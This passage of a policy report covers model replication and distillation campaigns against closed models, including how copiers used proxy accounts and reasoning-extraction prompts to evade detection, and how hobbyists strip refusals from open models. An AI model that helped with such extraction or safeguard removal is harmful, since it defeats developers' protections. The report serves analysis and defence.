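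They estimated that a training run cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had trained ten models with about $500,000 worth of free computing, and that the first had been the best. He also thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train the model for under $10,000.

Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most test texts. Shevlane describes their replica as generally performing slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the 774-million-parameter version. The replica was therefore more capable than any version of GPT-2 OpenAI had released at the time, though the largest of those was only one size below the full model.

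The students concluded that OpenAI's strategy had relied on the false assumption that GPT-2 was difficult to replicate. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising the text they produced.

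OpenAI accepted part of this. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote that secrecy could no longer work because the company had described the model and published smaller versions, so motivated people could build the full model themselves. But they thought the delay had been worthwhile, since it gave OpenAI and its partners nine months to study the risks. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, the software company Salesforce had published a slightly larger one. OpenAI said it was simply completing its original plan, though one employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

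Companies that sell computing also had reasons to help people rebuild GPT-2, and a developer's decision to withhold a model doesn't remove those reasons. Google designs its own AI chips, and Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted researchers to publish work that showed off the chips. It asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about Google giving away "dangerous compute". NVIDIA, a rival chip maker, trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 that August. It kept the weights private but published the code, which made it easier to train such models on NVIDIA's chips.

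### Attempts that nobody reports

Leahy's replica is a rare example of a failed recreation with published measurements, and it was nearly recorded as a success. If nobody had checked it, the case would look like evidence that an undergraduate could match OpenAI within four months for a few hundred euros.

Most failed attempts to recreate a model go unreported. Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how other replication projects were going but largely could not, because laboratories keep unpublished work private. The groups that OpenAI counted in August had described their own results, and it is unclear how many of their models were as good as GPT-2.

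Suppose ten groups try to rebuild a model, and two succeed after six months while eight give up. Someone collecting case histories would find only the two successes and might conclude that any competent group can rebuild the model in six months, when only one in five could. This error matters most to a government that wants to know whether a particular rival could rebuild a model. It matters less to a developer that wants to know how long its model will remain exclusive, because a single published success is enough to give everyone a copy.

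Some successful recreations may go unreported. A state that rebuilt a model for its intelligence service would have no reason to announce it, so the first publicly known recreation may not have been the earliest.

### How far the cost has fallen

In a January 2026 post (reproduced in Willison, 2026), Karpathy compared the cost of GPT-2 with that of a new model trained with nanochat, a small open training program. The new model scored higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a measure of ability that combines 22 tests.

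| Training run | Hardware and time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | 32 of Google's chips, 168 hours | $43,000 |
| Gokaslan and Cohen, 2019 | Google's chips | $50,000 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | 8 H100 chips, 24 hours | $672 |
| Karpathy, 2026 | 8 H100 chips, 3.04 hours | $73 |

The cost of reaching GPT-2's level of ability fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The hourly rent for the hardware fell about 11-fold, from $256 to $24, and the training time fell 55-fold. Faster chips account for some of the saved time and better training methods for the rest. The 2026 model only had to beat GPT-2's score, so the comparison doesn't show what it would cost to repeat OpenAI's original training. The lower figure of $20 that people sometimes quote is the price of Karpathy's 2024 run with the smallest version of GPT-2.

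The data also became easier to get when Gokaslan and Cohen published their recreated dataset as OpenWebText. The next person to rebuild GPT-2 could skip one of the slowest parts of the work. Facebook used the dataset to train the language model RoBERTa. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenWebText was the most downloaded of the 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February.

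Falling costs don't quickly put the newest models within an individual's reach. At the same rate, the cost of training a $100 million model would take about eight years to fall to $50,000. When a comparable model appears within months, it is because another well-funded organisation has paid for most of the same work.

### GPT-3, GPT-4o and o1

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was too expensive for students to rebuild with spare computing. It had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as Karpathy's 24-hour run. Even at that run's price and speed, the training would cost around $700,000, and chips were slower in 2020. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, its first product, partly, it said, to pay for its research.

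Leahy helped to found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out in 2020 to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. By early 2022 it had published a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. The group had the skill and a dataset it had assembled itself, but not enough computing power. A company, AI21 Labs, had already matched GPT-3's size in August 2021, but offered its model only as a hosted service. The first downloadable models of that size came in 2022, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of OPT-175B in May and BigScience, an international research project that used a French public supercomputer, released BLOOM to everyone in July. Other organisations had therefore built models of GPT-3's size about a year before the public could download one.

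Later delays were shorter. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, combined four tests into one score. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and Llama-2-70B, an early open-weight rival, scored 39.9. By December 2024, DeepSeek's open-weight V3 was within 1.4 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Original | First public | Comparable downloadable model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | The Brown replica, August 2019 | 6 months |
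| GPT-3 | June 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 (similar in size) | 25 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| o1 (preview version) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent model to write a long reasoning trace before answering. DeepSeek-R1, released four months later, was about as good at mathematics, although OpenAI had never published o1's method and hid its full traces from users. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had already trained, and it knew from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning worked. The four months are therefore how long a strong company took to add one new stage of training, and building the whole model took much longer.

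### The same data, different weights

None of these models has the same weights as the model it imitates, and a perfect copy of the dataset wouldn't have changed that, because training starts from random weights and different starting weights can lead to different final ones. For example, a model's output might be the product of two weights, *u* and *v*, trained in small steps until the output is 4. If both weights start at 1, they both end at 2. If *u* starts at 1 and *v* at 3, they end at about 1.3 and 3.1. Both versions give the right answer, and neither set of weights could be worked out from the training data alone.

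Even a developer who reuses the same starting weights and data order may get a slightly different model, because chips round their results. On a computer that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add many numbers at once, in an order that can change between runs. The differences are tiny at first but can grow over thousands of training steps.

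Fully open projects remove most of the other sources of variation. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data, code and settings for its OLMo models, along with versions saved during training, so nobody has to guess as Leahy did. This allowed Banaei and colleagues to re-run a stage of OLMo 2's training. An outsider can repeat the procedure and expect a model that behaves very similarly. To get exactly the same weights, they would also need the same starting point, compatible hardware and software that does arithmetic in a fixed order.

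A rebuilder who can't get the data legitimately may be able to use stolen data. In April 2026, attackers broke into Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US developers, and took four terabytes of data, 100 times the size of GPT-2's dataset. Toner told senators that much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. The kind of data matters more than the amount. Gokaslan and Cohen could approximate OpenAI's dataset because the pages were still on the web. Developers now also use examples that they pay people to write, and ratings of competing answers. A rival can't collect these from the web and, without the stolen data, would have to buy them.

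Stolen data would save a rival time and money in the later stages of training, but the rival would still have to train the model. The theft alone doesn't show that anyone has used the data this way. Thieves have also taken other information about AI development. Toner cites an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned how the company develops its technology, and Linwei Ding, a Google employee who took confidential files, many about Google's AI chips. In January 2026, Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act.

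### How far behind open models are now

Researchers estimate the delay by taking the best open-weight model's score and looking up when a closed model first reached it. If an open-weight model released in December matches a closed one released in September, the gap is three months.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. Epoch AI says this is about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the average at three months.

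*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are secret. The gap is probably wider on private benchmarks because developers can train for a public test, either deliberately or because its questions appear in their web data. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert more cautiously estimates that open models have been 6 to 18 months behind throughout their history.

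Open-weight models also trail closed models by more in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put that gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months that July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The two estimates overlap, so they don't show that the gap grew again between July and October.

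These figures depend on what companies choose to publish as well as on what they can build. A developer of open-weight models may be holding back a better one, and developers of closed models use new systems internally before selling access to them. The figures also do not separate independent work from distillation, which contributed to some of the open models.

### What withholding can buy

Some researchers concluded from GPT-2 that withholding a model is futile. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's staged release hadn't been particularly useful because the work was easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, cared more about the precedent. He thought developers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create some.

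The timing gives Clark's view some support. A full-size GPT-2 took six months to appear in public, although several groups said they had replicated the model by then. Technical difficulty can't explain all of that delay. Some companies chose to hold back, which gave OpenAI more time than secrecy alone would have. Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs also followed OpenAI's schedule, despite doubting that the model was dangerous, and Shevlane reports that NVIDIA kept its weights private to avoid bad publicity.

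That kind of restraint delays public access, but it does little to stop a government or criminal group from building a model for its own use. Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

It is also hard to say what harm the delay prevented. OpenAI's partners used the time to study how convincing people found the model's writing and how extremists might adapt it. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of GPT-2's text, which it considered too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model. Looking back on the decision in a 2024 essay that Willison quotes, Clark wrote that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when the risks will arrive and how severe they will be.

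The time before others recreate a model has a clearer use in cybersecurity, where a developer can let defenders use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. But a fix protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases. Six months is plenty of time for a browser maker that can update its users within weeks, but far too little for a hospital whose equipment nobody has updated in years.

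## Copying campaigns observed against deployed models

The US government and the developers of closed American models say that several companies have trained their open-weight models partly on answers from the closed ones. The accusations are based largely on the developers' own records of who sent queries, when, and what they asked for.

### What Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of accessing Claude through fraudulent accounts and using its answers to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

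| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What pointed to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
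| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax sent about four-fifths of this traffic. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, sent about 1 per cent.

Besides collecting answers to imitate, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning to reward a student model's better attempts. DeepSeek also showed Claude finished answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced them. In other requests, it asked Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways Chinese censors would accept. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

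Anthropic identified the companies partly from IP addresses and metadata attached to requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign as it happened. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

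### Why limits on single accounts miss the traffic

Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be about seven exchanges a day. A programmer whose coding tool sends a request at every step can make more than seven in an hour. If Anthropic had capped every account at 300 exchanges, the copiers would have needed about 53,000 accounts instead of 24,000, and many honest customers would have hit the cap.

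The accounts came through commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other leading models. These services spread requests over large pools of accounts, some on Anthropic's own API and some on cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Such mixing makes copying harder to detect in batches of traffic, as it did for the MMD detector.

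Each request can also look harmless on its own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send that, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from shared payment methods or identical timing, before it can judge what they are doing.

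### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had made similar accusations against DeepSeek earlier that month, in a memo to a US House committee on China. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI first raised the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. According to The News, OpenAI's memo described accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that accessed its models through third-party routers and other methods that hid the source of their requests. Just Security reports that the employees also wrote code to collect answers automatically. Because OpenAI and Anthropic run separate services, each company's accusations give the other's some support.

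Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini's full reasoning instead of the summary customers normally receive. The prompts instructed Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the user's language. Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

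Google attributed the copying attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and did not present them as mainly Chinese. It had seen no direct attacks on its leading models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. Google also said that copying rarely threatens a service's ordinary users, because the harm falls on the developer.

### Bigger campaigns and borrowed customers

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives Anthropic's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Three months later, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distillation in a threat report (2026) covering activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as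 Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the February total for three companies. Each request contained the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this shared instruction to tie all the accounts to one coordinated effort. According to Infobae, Alibaba turned these reasoning traces into fine-tuning data for three versions of its Qwen models.

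Moonshot and DeepSeek used a method that is harder to recognise. Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests for its Kimi models to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did something similar with requests that arrived through certain programming tools. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic alleges both companies then trained on the answers. Forwarding alone wouldn't prove this, because a company might do it only to give its customers better answers.

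The forwarded questions came from real customers, so a detector that looks for unnatural queries has little to flag. The MMD detector missed copiers who sent mostly real chatbot requests for the same reason. Forwarding can also expose the customers. Exame reports that some exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments, and that Anthropic didn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers where their questions were going.

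Anthropic's figures imply very different amounts of traffic per account.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | unknown |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 | 470 |
| Moonshot's forwarding, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
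| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |

A daily limit might have slowed Alibaba in the summer, but no practical limit would catch accounts that send six requests a day.

The two rows for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. Their periods overlap by five weeks, yet the later row has five times as many exchanges from one-seventh as many accounts. Anthropic may have counted only the accounts that used the fixed instruction, or only those active at the peak, when traffic reached nearly three million exchanges a day. Either way, the average of 43,000 exchanges per account could be misleading.

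### The White House memo and the agencies' advisory

The US government first made the accusation formally on 23 April, in memorandum NSTM-4 to the heads of federal agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). Its author, Michael Kratsios, the office's director, wrote that foreign campaigns were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). He said that the foreign entities were mainly in China but named no companies (Defense One, 2026). Axios suggested that the memo, sent three weeks before a planned meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, could complicate Trump's trip to Beijing (*U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

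In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies describe the proxy services, which they call "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions that the companies bought in bulk and shared among developers. They also say the companies' systems switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one, and check the quality of the answers for signs of a defence. These checks might let a copier notice altered answers before training on them, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay hoped to avoid.

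The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It reports that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of those models came out. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), came out after the period the agencies gave. DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the list may refer to later versions. If so, it provides little information about how DeepSeek built the original R1, which surprised the industry.

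The advisory also groups activities that raise different concerns. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to collect its answers. MiniMax's engineers used Claude's programming tool to write and review the company's own software. That may have broken Anthropic's rules, but using a model to write code isn't the same as training another model on its answers.

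### What the providers can see

A provider's records are good evidence of what happened on its own service. They can show that thousands of accounts sent nearly identical requests, paid with the same cards or changed targets on the same day. They can also make it likely that a particular company was responsible, especially when metadata links the accounts to its employees. But outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic published its conclusions and some examples but not the underlying logs. It could hardly publish them in full without exposing other customers who used the same proxy services.

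Once answers leave its system, Anthropic can't observe how many a company kept, which model it trained on them, or how much that model improved. It infers the purpose from the requests. This inference is fairly reliable when somebody asks for millions of reasoning traces in a fixed format, but less reliable for forwarded customer questions and ordinary programming. The totals could be too high if they include such uses, or too low because they omit undetected traffic.

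Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the findings, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argued in February that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are, because people mistake copied abilities for independent progress. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company cited distillation again in July while calling for tighter controls. This interest is a reason to treat the company's conclusions about China's progress separately from its traffic counts, which could still be accurate.

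### China's response and the Reuters review

The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chinese officials took a milder position in private. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique at talks in Chengdu in July and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters interviewed the official for a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, and NDTV published the review in November 2026.

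Many of the uses Reuters found were public. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan said they used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

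American academics also distil companies' models. Toner told senators that outside researchers commonly do this with the major companies' models, and that people largely accept it if the result won't compete commercially with the original. The s1 project, for example, trained a Qwen model on Gemini's reasoning. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, and companies that break those terms breach their contracts. Using false identities and hiding locations makes the conduct harder to defend as normal research, but doesn't settle whether it is theft.

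The US agencies say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation, mainly so that factories can run smaller and cheaper models, but contain no instructions to distil American ones. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that they lacked clear instructions, at least on this point.

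### How much copying explains

The US agencies say distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They base this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

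Toner's view is close to theirs. She thinks distillation is probably not the main reason Chinese companies keep up. In April she found strong evidence that these companies were distilling American models, but thought other factors mattered at least as much. She considers Chinese scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative" and thinks a policy that assumes otherwise would be mistaken. She testified before Anthropic reported Alibaba's much larger campaigns, so she might now give distillation more weight. But larger campaigns don't change her other point, that distillation can't replace the rest of the training process.

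Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios said in the White House memo that copiers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models, and instead produce similar ones to sell at a lower price. This fits the experiments in which student models learned particular skills from a teacher model but lacked much of its factual knowledge.

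The size of the campaigns suggests that they could help more with the later stages of training than with the initial stage. At 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens. Toner describes the text collections behind leading models as several trillion words, so the answers would be a small part of what a new model needs for its initial training. But 151 million is nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1, so it would be a very large supply for the later stages.

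Query volume is a poor guide to how much a model improves, since s1 needed only a thousand well-chosen examples and extra queries hardly helped in the benchmark of copying attacks. The companies may put great effort into distillation, as the agencies say, and still make most of their progress in other ways, as Toner argues.

Measuring distillation's contribution directly would require training the same model with and without answers from American models. The Chinese companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish the result. Anthropic's attempts to cut off the supply of answers may provide a rough test. If distillation is the main reason for the Chinese companies' progress, new models trained without it should fall further behind. The result would be hard to interpret, because copiers can switch to another American provider and the US government is also tightening chip restrictions.

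Anthropic says that copying on this scale requires advanced chips, so chip restrictions also limit copying. That is true of training on the copied model's answers. But the American provider's chips generate those answers, so distillation also lets a company with few chips use some of a competitor's computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

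### Identity checks and limits on reasoning

Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had used most often. It had already barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that Anthropic expected the 2025 ban to cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Within hours of the ban, Zhipu was offering a kit to help Claude's customers move to its own models. The February figures suggest that the ban did more to remove paying customers than to stop determined copiers, who could reach Claude through proxy services.

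The three agencies also recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of accounts that run day and night or reach their maximum usage immediately. Their other suggestions include sending suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Toner warned that measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity and make the products harder to use.

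In October, Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that copiers extracted by 90 to 99 per cent. The safeguards include limits on moving reasoning between accounts and filters that block attempts to extract it. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* adds that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects on its own service, so some copiers may have moved elsewhere or found a method it hasn't noticed. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Zhipu gave up on Claude Fable 5 when the safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to an older Claude model and one from another developer. Anthropic also said it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

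Anthropic's measures against copying also affect honest customers. The company puts false alarms at less than 0.1 per cent, which could still mean up to 1,000 blocked requests per million legitimate ones. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even though the customer gets no answer. Anthropic also warns that software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it, may need changes. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers.

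### Shared warnings and proposed penalties

Copiers spread their requests over several providers, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information under a 2015 cybersecurity law. But Toner told senators that the companies' lawyers advise them to limit this sharing because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. She asked the Justice Department to publish guidance on what is allowed. According to The Next Web, the April memo commits the government to sharing intelligence with the companies and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable.

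Penalties were still proposals in late 2026. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced in the House on 15 April, would require the government to assess copying campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill a week later. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass the bill and put the Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not done so by mid-October.

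In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chip-making equipment to the annual defence package, which still had to pass. The restrictions would make it harder for Chinese companies to train any model, including one trained on another model's answers, but American suppliers would lose sales. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October, though it already expects no revenue from the country.

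Toner advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation, because nobody knows how much it contributes or how well companies can prevent it. She worried that such measures would restrict how American companies sell their products, or take staff away from detecting AI use in cyberattacks. She preferred measures that also help against theft and other misuse, such as better security inside the companies and intelligence gathering on whether Chinese developers coordinate their campaigns.

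## What has happened to models after public release

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home leaves almost no records, whereas a copying campaign leaves them on the servers of the company that runs the original model. Researchers studying how people use released models therefore have to work from public copies, published applications, and the criminal material that charities and police come across.

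### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta licensed it only for non-commercial research and considered applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories case by case. Approved researchers received the files themselves, so any of them could pass the files on, and one shared copy was enough to undo the restriction.

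Within days, a user of the forum 4chan had posted the full model on BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so no central computer has to hold it. Meta did not deny the leak. It said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and that it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness.

Meta then tried to get copies removed on copyright grounds. In a notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Meta (2023) asked for the removal of one project and added that all or most of the copies other users had made of it probably infringed too. VICE found that a GitHub page Meta had complained about was offline. But Meta never regained control of the model, because no company runs BitTorrent and can take a file down from it, and a notice to a website doesn't remove the copies on people's own computers.

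In a June 2023 letter, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta that it should have known LLaMA would spread, and asked how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to stop them sharing the files (U.S. Senate, 2023). LLaMA also had few safeguards. Asked for a note from a son pretending to need money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. Yet three months after the leak, the actual uses the senators could cite were fairly mild. People had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate Tinder conversations, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot on it that they soon withdrew because it gave wrong and troubling answers.

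Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it the same day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Several people had downloaded the model in those few hours, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face.

### Counting altered models

Since then, people have routinely altered open models as a hobby so that the models stop refusing requests, and they publish the results, usually under the label "uncensored". The most complete survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the AI security research company 10a Labs, covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for 55 terms that suggest a model has been altered this way, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything that 15 known producers had published.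 It then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results.

GPT-5 classed 3,471 models as original altered models and another 8,164 as compressed copies of such models. A compressed copy stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Until late 2025, people published about 89 new altered models a month. Then someone released a program that automates the alteration, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

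At least 1,055 accounts had altered a model, and most of them had published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 per cent of the compressed copies. Each original had an average of 2.4 copies, usually under somebody else's account, so the model remains available after the original is removed. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 compressed models, but 10a Labs says that other copies of them remain elsewhere.

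10a Labs did not run the models or check GPT-5's sorting against human judgements, so its figures partly reflect what uploaders say about their own work. There is separate evidence that models with this label usually do refuse less. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories with a similar keyword search and tested 20 representative altered models on unsafe requests, such as for election disinformation or help with a crime. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of these requests and unaltered models with 19.2 per cent. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. A person with a modest computer can therefore run a model that refuses very little, although small models also know less and make more mistakes.

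A third survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), counts models that lack safeguards, including some that never had any. It mapped how 17,104 models descended from one another and the datasets used to train them. Starting from 1,218 known examples, the researchers used a program to infer which of the others lacked safeguards, and arrived at 11,598. They checked 84 of these at random and all were correct, which suggests an error rate below about 4 per cent. The most popular model they name, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that never had safeguards. Because this survey counts a broader category than the other two, the difference between the three totals can't be used to measure growth.

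Models also matter less than what people build with them. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. It judged that 411 of them, a quarter, were designed for malicious uses such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The others, mostly chatbots, security tools and programs that process documents, could be used for good or harm. Few had much of a following. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's mark of approval, an average of seven each.

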